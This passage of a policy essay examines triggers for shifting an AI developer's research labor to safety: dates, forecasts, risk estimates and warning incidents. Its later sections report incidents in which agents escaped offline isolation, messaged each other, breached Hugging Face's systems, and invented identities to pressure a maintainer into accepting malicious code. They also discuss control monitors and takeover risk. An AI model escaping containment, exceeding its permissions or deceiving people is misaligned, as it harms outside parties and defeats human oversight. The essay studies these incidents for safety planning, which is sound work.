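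Everyone knows when a date has passed, although outsiders would still need the company's records to confirm that safety's share of AI research labor rose. Managers can also prepare for a date by hiring supervisors, reserving compute and building benchmarks for safety agents, which removes most of the response time. The hypothetical developer from the lead-time example needs 3 months to respond to a surprise. If it prepared in advance and the danger came 8 months after the date, it would do 320 units of safety work instead of 215.

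A fixed date doesn't move when AI progress speeds up, so models may become dangerous before it arrives. A trigger based on a capability threshold would fire sooner, because models would reach the threshold sooner.

### What an earlier date buys

Suppose danger has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and the extra safety work takes 12 months from the day of the shift. If the developer shifts in January 2029, it will finish the work at the end of that year, with a 50% chance that the danger has already arrived.

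The benefit of an earlier date depends on how the risk is spread over the years. The simplest assumption is that, from 2027 on, danger has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. For the total chance to reach 50% after three years, the yearly chance has to be 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 21%.

| Date of shift | Chance that the work finishes too late | Extra labor moved to safety by the end of 2029 |
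|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 21% | 1,260 units |
| January 2028 | 37% | 840 units |
| January 2029 | 50% | 420 units |
| January 2030 | 60% | 0 units |

Moving the shift from January 2029 to January 2028 lowers the chance of finishing too late by 13 percentage points. It also diverts 420 units of labor from capability research or other work. The extra year determines whether the shift finishes in time only if the danger arrives during 2029. Both shifts finish too late if the danger arrives before then, though the earlier one will have achieved more, and both finish in time if it arrives afterward.

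By the earlier formula for false alarms, a 13% chance that the extra year decides the outcome is enough to justify it if being late is at least about seven times as bad as moving the labor a year too soon. Shifting the labor a year earlier would be much more valuable with a more precise forecast. For example, if the danger were certain to come in 2029 or 2030, with equal chances, the earlier shift would cut the chance of being late from 50% to zero.

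The developer could also spread the increase over several dates, with a safety share of 15% in 2027, 25% in 2028 and 40% from 2029. By the end of 2027, it would have done 180 units of safety work, compared with 60 if it planned a single jump in January 2028 or January 2029. By the end of 2028, the total would be 480 units, compared with 540 for the January 2028 jump and 120 for the January 2029 jump. When nobody knows the right year for the shift, some early work seems worth having even if the full shift comes later.

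### How far forecasts spread

Published forecasts are far too imprecise to settle the date. The AI Futures Project, a group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

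The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Metaculus, a public forecasting site, combines the predictions of about 1,900 users for its question on the first general AI system. The last column of the table shows the range from the date by which forecasters give the event a 25% chance to the date by which they give it a 75% chance.

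| Forecaster | Event | Median | 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | – |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | – |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
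| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | – |

These forecasts are for different events, so the gap of more than 20 years isn't all due to disagreement. An automated coder needs far fewer skills than AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it. That AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Most of the survey panel also has to agree that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and the dates in the table assume that it does.

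A later update from the AI Futures Project moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier, and a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group now says its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a long pause would make them too early. Because none of these events is the danger itself, a developer that uses one of the dates still has to explain how long before or after the event it expects to need the extra safety work.

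Small disagreements about the present can also move a forecast by years. The AI Futures Project's simplest model uses coding uplift U, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. It assumes that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate until U is high enough for an automated coder:

months left = doubling time × log2((U at automated coder − 1) / (U today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today and 20 at the automated coder, with a doubling time of 5 months, which puts the automated coder 21 months away. If today's uplift is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, it is 13 months away. If today's uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it is 44 months away. Two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they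 acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

### How far forecasts move

A fixed schedule also stays tied to the forecast its authors believed when they wrote it. In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. A copy saved by Longterm Wiki shows April 2033 a year later, and by October 2026 the median had moved earlier again, to November 2030. A developer that planned to shift one year before the median would have chosen April 2029, April 2032 or November 2029, depending on when it wrote the plan.

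Individual forecasters also revise their dates in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2027 by the end of 2022, and December 2030 by January 2026. Three months later, he and Lifland had moved their medians for AI that matches top human experts earlier by about a year and a half.

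Expert forecasts can also lag behind AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This doesn't refute a median forecast of 2050 for a much harder event, but a developer would be unwise to wait until the 2040s on the strength of that forecast.

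Revising the date as forecasts change is sensible, but a date that managers can postpone whenever forecasts move later is not much of a commitment. One compromise would let managers bring the date forward freely but require outside approval for any delay.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known dated promise of safety resources failed long before its deadline. In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, it disbanded the team, which had about 25 people.

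Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to 20%. Executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The pledge was also too vague to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, a team that got 1–2% in its first year was on schedule, so nobody could have proved a breach until the final year.

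Another problem was that OpenAI promised a fraction of the compute it had already secured. If a company's compute doubled every year, 20% of the starting amount would be 1.25% of the total four years later. A dated rule should define the safety share as a fraction of current research labor and give a figure for every quarter, which is how often OpenAI reassessed its compute budget.

Even a precise figure needs someone with the power to defend it. Several of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after its co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said the problems had existed from the start. When Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of compute.

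### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a better model because it sets public goals with dates and logs changes to them. Anthropic hopes the goals will act as a "forcing function" for work that needs many departments to cooperate. The goals concern finished projects rather than a share of labor, but they show how well a company keeps to dates it chose.

The record so far is mixed. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the first phase of its experimental security projects from May 15 to September 30 because it judged that broader security improvements would do more good in the meantime. It later reported that it had "broadly achieved" the goals, though it had put less work into physical security controls. In October, it announced that it had met its goal of beating its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks, before the target date of January 1, 2027. Its automated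 system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons.

The goal closest to alignment research did worse. "Upholding Claude's Constitution", named after the document that describes how Claude should behave, was the only dated alignment goal on Anthropic's May 2026 list. Its target was October 1, and Anthropic retired it on October 19. Anthropic had done much of the work but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a fair reason to drop them. Retiring the goal leaves the roadmap without a dated alignment goal while Anthropic considers which ones would be most effective.

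Anthropic also thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have finished most of its goals by then, but its broad security goal isn't due until July 1, 2027. So even a company that publishes its dates and forecast together can set a deadline that falls after the danger it is preparing for.

### The EU's postponed duties

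Legal deadlines can slip too. The EU's AI Act was due to impose duties on "high-risk" AI systems from August 2, 2026. These include systems that analyze CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications, as Euronews (2025) explains. In June 2026, the EU moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) described the change as in force on July 29, four days before the original deadline.

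Part of the reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. The duties don't concern research labor, but a labor shift could be delayed in the same way if safety projects weren't ready for the agents by the chosen date. Earlier deadlines for the preparations would reveal the problem while there was still time to fix it.

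### Dates as backstops

The European Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties start 6 or 12 months after it decided that enough support for compliance was in place, but no later than the same dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Cooley (2025) objected that the proposal had no clear test for whether support was adequate, which left the timing uncertain. The final law dropped the condition and kept the dates.

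A developer could use a date as the same kind of backstop, so that the safety share rises when another trigger fires, or on the date if none has. Suppose the other triggers miss the danger 30% of the time, and a January 2029 backstop is too late 50% of the time. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen 15% of the time. They are probably related, because very fast progress can create the danger before the tests detect it and before the date arrives, so the chance that both fail could be closer to 30%.

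A backstop date can reasonably be later than a date that is the only trigger. In the same example, moving the backstop from January 2029 to January 2031 raises the chance that it comes too late from 50% to 69%. But the chance that every trigger fails rises only from 15% to 21%, if the failures are unrelated. The later date also lets the developer avoid moving 840 units of labor unnecessarily if the danger is still far away.

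A backstop date also changes who bears the burden of proof, and it limits how long neglected tests or an inconclusive trial can delay the shift. Without it, the safety share stays low until somebody shows that a model has reached a threshold, so the delay can last indefinitely.

If the date arrives before any other trigger has fired, either the danger is further away than people expected or the tests have missed it. The developer could put some of the extra labor into finding out which, by building new tests and paying outsiders to repeat the old ones. After six months or so, it could use the results to decide whether the safety share can come back down.

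## Estimates of catastrophic risk

A developer could base the trigger on the estimated probability of a catastrophe, since test scores and dates matter to a trigger only because people fear one. For example, the developer might have to spend a larger share of its research labor on safety when the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe exceeds 1% a year, or almost 10% over a decade.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, but much harder to evaluate reliably.

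### How other industries set limits

Aviation and nuclear power have used risk thresholds for decades. Under US rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two limits like these, and a company whose risk falls between them has to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

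According to Koessler and colleagues, some regulators base their limits on risks that people accept in everyday life, such as driving, and a few compare costs and benefits. Most seem to copy other regulators, and many set the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million per year. They agree much less about disasters, with limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

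A 1% limit for AI is 10,000 times the loosest of those figures, for an event that could kill far more people. But a labor trigger only has to mark the point where extra safety work is worth more than the work it replaces, not the point where risk becomes unacceptable. A 1% limit makes sense under the earlier formula for false alarms if a missed trigger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 2% limit makes sense if it is 49 times as bad.

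Aviation also has data that AI lacks, from testing parts until they fail and from records of many crashes and near misses. There is no record of AI catastrophes, and their absence proves little. On that evidence alone, ruling out a yearly risk of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Somebody who initially thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20% should, after one year without a catastrophe, assign only a 55% probability to the 1% figure. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, similarly argues that the lack of a big disaster is only modest evidence against rising risk.

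### How to build an estimate

When there is no record of catastrophes to draw on, a developer can break a possible catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, developed at the risk-management organization SaferAI. The researchers choose a set of representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method of attack. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and the damage from a successful attack. They first make these estimates without AI, then estimate how AI would change them.

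Suppose 10 groups each try to cause a catastrophic cyberattack twice a year. Each attempt has a 20% chance of getting in, then a 10% chance of staying hidden, a 10% chance of reaching a critical system and a 5% chance of doing catastrophic damage. An attempt therefore succeeds 0.01% of the time (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05), and with 20 attempts a year, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is about 0.2%. If AI doubles the chance of success at every step, an attempt becomes 16 times as likely to succeed and the yearly risk rises to about 3%.

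Errors in the probabilities also multiply. If the experts set each of the four probabilities 50% too high, their estimate would be about five times too high, and an estimate of 3% would mean a true risk of about 0.6%. Modest errors can therefore put an estimate on the wrong side of a 2% limit.

The probabilities with AI come from expert elicitation, in which experts first answer separately, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them. For each figure, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

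Murray and colleagues tie these judgments to test results. For instance, they might ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a particular coding task were the hardest one its AI could reliably solve. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. A developer can then use a new model's score to look up the estimated risk without calling the panel back, which would make its response much faster, at least until models saturate the test.

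One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. Its answers followed the same trend as those of one of two human groups. On one risk model, however, it rated AI that had mastered a popular hacking test as substantially less useful to attackers than the human experts did.

The final calculation draws many random values from the experts' ranges and works out the risk for each draw. This produces a spread of possible risks rather than one falsely precise number. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the spread probably understates the total risk when rare events cause most of the harm, which is the case that matters for catastrophe. For simplicity, they leave out routes to harm that nobody listed.

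Murray and colleagues have tested the method extensively only on cyberattacks. Cyberattack experts can consult decades of breach reports and lists of known flaws, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, while experts on biological weapons have to reason mostly about attacks that never happened. The risk of a takeover by AI systems is even harder to estimate, because that risk doesn't exist without AI and so there is no baseline to start from.

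### How the choice of average decides

Even when a panel answers every question, someone must combine its answers into one number. For example, five experts might put the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, while a developer must shift labor to safety if the risk exceeds 2%.

| Way of combining the five estimates | Result | Does the 2% limit trigger a shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle estimate) | 1% | No |
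| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) | 1.4% | No |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 2.2% | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.3% | Yes |

A single expert can also reverse two of these results. If the most worried expert said 3% instead of 20%, the arithmetic mean would fall to 1.9% and no labor would shift. If the least worried expert said 0.7% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would rise just above 2%. If any expert said 0%, the geometric mean would be 0% whatever the others said.

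Experts disagree widely about existential risk from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites estimates from 1,321 AI researchers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. The paper also reports language models' answers to the same question, which averaged 10.2% and varied only a fifth as much. The models' closer agreement isn't reassuring, because the typical answer rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. A developer that used AI systems as its expert panel could therefore determine whether the estimate crossed a 10% limit by choosing cheaper or more expensive models.

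The arithmetic mean seems right for a labor shift. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be correct, the chance of a catastrophe next year is 5.3%, and the developer should use this probability when comparing the consequences of a missed trigger and a false alarm. Murray and colleagues also give each expert equal weight when they combine the results. But the arithmetic mean depends heavily on who is on the panel, so the developer should choose both the experts and the formula before anyone gives an estimate.

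### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic rates the risk from its own models in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models will contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. For Claude Opus 4.8, it still rated the risk very low "but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", as quoted by Mowshowitz.

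Anthropic doesn't attach numbers to the terms it uses for risk, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the risk has changed. If "very low" covered everything from 0.01% to 1% a year, for instance, the risk could increase a hundredfold without the description changing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, reports that the company had assessed its most capable general-access model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, repeats the new rating and attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

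The rating therefore changed only after the incidents. The revision also seems to reflect uncertainty more than worse behavior, since Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated behavioral audit. For a labor trigger, uncertainty is a good reason to raise the estimate. But *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, dramatic failure. The estimate could therefore fall again as memories fade.

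Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to explain whether the benefits justify the risk, but it sets no numerical limit and attaches no consequence to a rise in the rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use with the higher rating. The company may have moved researchers to safety work because of the incidents, but a developer that wanted a higher rating to trigger such a move would have to write that into its policy.

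Risk ratings can also be wrong because they assume that safeguards work. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The company had disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, that went unnoticed for eleven months. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at low but was less confident in it, partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

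Outside reviewers don't always accept the ratings. METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* was more positive about the August report, because Anthropic disclosed alarming information that it didn't have to. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported one such disclosure, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

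### What outsiders estimate

Some outsiders put the danger much higher. Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US government's CAISI until 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking only for himself in the Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them.

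His best-known estimate is that the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly as they could, in the easiest way they could. He hopes the actual chance is much lower because developers will take more care, but he considers it exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He also stresses that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable events to calculate it from, so any number is a subjective opinion.

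The estimate of roughly 50% has no clear time period. If the annual risk were constant, it would be about 21% a year over three years, or almost 7% a year over ten. Either figure would exceed a 2% limit, but the estimate assumes that developers take the easiest path.

Anthropic rates the risk from models it already has, while Christiano is talking about systems the whole industry might build over the next few years, so their estimates don't directly contradict each other. Choosing a labor trigger requires estimating something closer to what Christiano estimates, because extra safety work takes months to help and today's models may be harmless even if their successors are not.

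Outside estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. Its examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts estimated that, on current trends, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing such harm within five years. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, so any one of the 18 would exceed a 2% annual limit by itself.

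If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. The risks surely overlap, but the figure is high enough to suggest that the experts may also have overestimated some of them. The list also includes environmental harm and inequality, which alignment research would do little to prevent. The trigger should count only the risks that extra safety research could reduce.

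The right limit also depends on which risks it covers. As Koessler and colleagues explain, US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, roughly the sum of the old limits. Similarly, a limit for AI takeover alone should be lower than one that also covers cyberattacks and biological weapons.

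### How much lead time an estimate gives

A risk estimate gives the chance that a catastrophe happens before the response is complete, not the date it will happen. Suppose the yearly risk is 2% when the trigger fires and doubles every 4 months. The chance of catastrophe during the hypothetical developer's 3-month response is about 0.7%, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% about 25 months after the trigger fires. Lowering the trigger threshold to 1% would make it fire 4 months earlier.

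A bad estimate can use up much of that time. If the panel estimates the risk at 2% when it is 20%, the chance of catastrophe during the response is about 6%, and it reaches 50% after only 12 months.

Estimates also go out of date. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. Just before the next report, an estimate could therefore be 7 months old. If the risk doubled every 4 months, it would by then have grown 3.4-fold, so a published estimate of 0.6% could mean an actual risk of 2%. Anthropic reduces this problem by publishing extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A developer that used risk as a trigger would need at least these extra analyses,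 and probably monthly updates.

### When the shift switches off its own trigger

If the extra safety work succeeds, the estimated risk falls, and the trigger may then end the shift. Suppose the risk is 3% a year, the limit is 2%, and moving labor to safety reduces the risk to 1.5%. A simple rule would then move the labor back. Some of the improvement, such as a better training method, would last, but some would depend on the people and agents who had left, so the risk could rise above 2% again.

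The usual way of managing risk has this feedback problem. In the process Koessler and colleagues describe, a company estimates a risk, adds safety measures if it exceeds the threshold, and then estimates it again. This works well for deciding whether to release a model, because the measures stay in place afterward. Anthropic's Risk Reports also assess the risk that remains after safeguards. A low rating may mean that the models are harmless or that a lot of safety work is keeping the risk low. The developer should move labor away from safety only in the first case.

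The developer can fix this by asking the panel for two estimates, one with the shift and one without it, and comparing only the second with the limit. In the example, the estimate without the shift would stay at 3%, so the extra labor would remain on safety. The difference between the two estimates, 1.5 percentage points, would also give the panel's estimate of how much the shift was reducing risk. If that difference shrank to almost nothing, the developer would have reason to try different safety projects, or to end the shift even though the risk was still high.

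Forecasters already make estimates of this kind. Christiano's 50% estimate is roughly the risk if developers take no extra care. The 272 experts gave a second set of estimates that assumed pragmatic safety measures. In that set, several risks, including dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, stayed above 10%.

Estimating what the risk would have been without the shift gets harder over time. After three months, people can easily imagine what the developer would have done otherwise, but after two years the developer has different models, staff and perhaps rivals, so the comparison is mostly guesswork. The developer could limit this problem by asking the panel to estimate what would happen if the extra labor left safety work tomorrow, which is closer to the actual decision.

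Safety research can also raise the estimate. A larger team will find more faults, so the developer may look more dangerous because it searched harder. Those faults are a reason to continue the shift, but managers might instead conclude that the spending has made things worse. Comparing the two estimates helps here too, since a newly discovered fault raises both.

### Whether an estimate can bind anyone

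The best reason to use estimated risk as the signal is that the other signals can change independently of the danger. Murray and colleagues object that capability thresholds leave out who might attack, what they would target and how the harm would occur. If hospitals and power companies fixed their security, for instance, the same model would be less dangerous with the same test scores. Risk estimates also put cyberattacks, pathogens and takeover on one scale, so a developer can see which most needs the labor. Estimating each step separately also helps people find where they disagree. Two experts who put the risk at 0.1% and 20% might differ almost entirely over whether a model could escape its developer's monitoring, which someone could then test.

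However, the invented panel's highest estimate is 200 times its lowest, and arithmetic can't show which is right. A manager who doesn't want to move labor can always find a qualified expert with a lower number, or count only the risk that the company's models add to the risk from everyone else's. Even Christiano, who is extremely worried, doesn't claim that his number is based on more than judgment. A rule based on such numbers would probably restart the argument every time, although the purpose of a rule is to settle it in advance.

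Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform high-stakes decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Their advice is about decisions such as whether to release a model. A labor shift is easier to reverse, so an unreliable estimate can reasonably have more influence over it.

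Still, their indirect approach suits a labor trigger well. Suppose a panel considers five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and estimates the yearly risk once AI can solve each one at 0.2%, 0.6%, 1.5%, 4% and 10%. A 2% limit falls between the third and fourth tasks, so the developer would shift labor when a model solves the third. If the estimates are wrong by a factor of two or three, the right trigger is about one task earlier or later. The experts debate the risk once, before anyone knows which model will reach the threshold, and after that the developer only has to test whether a model can solve the chosen task.

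The panel could meet again every few months to check whether the third task is still the right one. If the panel's estimate exceeded 2% before any model had solved that task, the developer could inform its board and order more tests. Koessler and colleagues suggest both responses when a risk threshold is crossed. The developer could also start preparing safety projects for the extra labor.

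## Warning incidents

When Anthropic raised its risk rating in August, it cited what models had done in cybersecurity tests. A developer could tie the shift of labor toward safety directly to such events instead of to a rating. A warning incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its instructions, in a way that suggests worse could follow. Using these incidents as the trigger doesn't require agreement on a benchmark, a forecast or a probability.

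### Severity and near misses

On October 16, 2026, three US agencies (the standards body NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA) gave a useful definition of a "control incident". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* summarizes it as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or attacker. This excludes criminals' use of a model that follows their instructions, which is sensible if the extra labor is going to alignment and control. The definition is part of a set of ten voluntary practices, from preparation to reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

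Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* warns against treating every failure as a loss of control. It distinguishes unauthorized actions, failed interventions, and systems that nobody can bring back under control. Almost all the incidents in 2026 fell into the first and least serious category, so a trigger needs an additional level of severity within it.

| Level | What happens | Example from 2026 |
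|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor breach | An agent exceeds its instructions and does little harm | OpenAI agents reposted public information from a US regulator |
| 2. Serious breach | An agent breaks into an outsider's systems or does similar damage | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 3. Failed intervention | People try to stop an agent and can't do it in time | Possibly OpenAI's September 20 escape |
| 4. Loss of control | Nobody can bring the system back under control | None known |

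The September case is uncertain. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) also says in its headline that a kill switch failed, but OpenAI says it contained the incident.

A near miss is an event that would have reached a higher level if luck or a last line of defense hadn't stopped it. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents had taken unauthorized actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The effects were those of a minor breach, but the same behavior by the agent would have caused a serious one if the maintainer had been less careful. A trigger should therefore weight a near miss almost as heavily as the event it nearly became.

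### What a written trigger would have to specify

A rule like "move labor to safety after a serious incident" would start an argument after every incident. A usable version would have to settle at least the following:

- Which level counts, and how many near misses add up to one serious breach.
- Whether incidents at other companies count, and incidents in tests with safeguards switched off.
- Whether the clock starts at the event, at the first alert or when somebody understands what happened.
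- Who assigns the level, and by what deadline.
- How far the safety share rises, for what kind of work, and when it may fall again.

Companies often point out that their models misbehaved only in tests without the usual safeguards. This matters to customers, but a trigger that excluded such tests would have missed most of the serious incidents of 2026.

The rule also shouldn't depend on why the agent acted as it did. When Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, it described them as closer to operational failures because the models kept saying they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way, and it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed. A trigger limited to misalignment would not have fired in July but would have fired weeks later over the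 same events. A better rule would classify an incident by what the agent did and leave the cause to investigators. It could also count any incident still unclassified after two weeks at the higher level.

In a technical report published in August, OpenAI said it plans similar "severity-based escalation triggers" for behavior such as trying to get around a boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission. Each level of severity will have its own response. The responses described so far are about containing and fixing the model, but OpenAI could also set a share of AI research labor for safety at each level.

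### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. They were stuck, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Looking for answers elsewhere, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13 and took credentials and some private data. Nobody had told them to do this. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

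OpenAI calls this incident a "warning shot", but there were earlier warnings. The first message between agents dates from May 12. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the same behavior, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed a shared service. The leaders handling the outage didn't realize what the messages meant, and OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs.

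The people who saw the behavior had no rule that counted unauthorized contact between isolated agents as a near miss. Such a rule could have fired in late May, more than six weeks before the breach.

### What the companies did

OpenAI stopped the tests on July 20 and had shut down the whole family of research models by July 23, except for one version that it found and shut down on July 29. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until August 28. None of this followed from a rule agreed in advance. OpenAI says it paused to take the time it needed, citing both the breach and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cyber. It's therefore hard to say how much of this OpenAI would have done in response to the breach alone.

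OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but it didn't say how many or for how long. Alignment research probably gained some labor, but outsiders can't tell how much or whether the staff have since gone back.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing other incidents from the summer. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The hypothetical developer takes three months to respond, so it would hardly have begun to move labor before the pause ended.

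One response is now close to automatic. When OpenAI's monitors raise an alert of the highest severity, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule has a threshold, a deadline and a default, and most triggers in the frontier safety frameworks lack at least one of these. But like the other pauses, it only stops work and does not shift labor toward safety.

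Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber tests. It also paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning) for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31. Here too, the company describes decisions it made at the time rather than a preset rule.

The best-known change linked to these incidents, Anthropic's move of 150 product engineers to security, began months before the company knew of any of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the effort to early April, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists it among the changes made in response. The security team started the move because Claude Mythos Preview had become worth stealing and because Anthropic's own use of agents had outgrown its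 controls.

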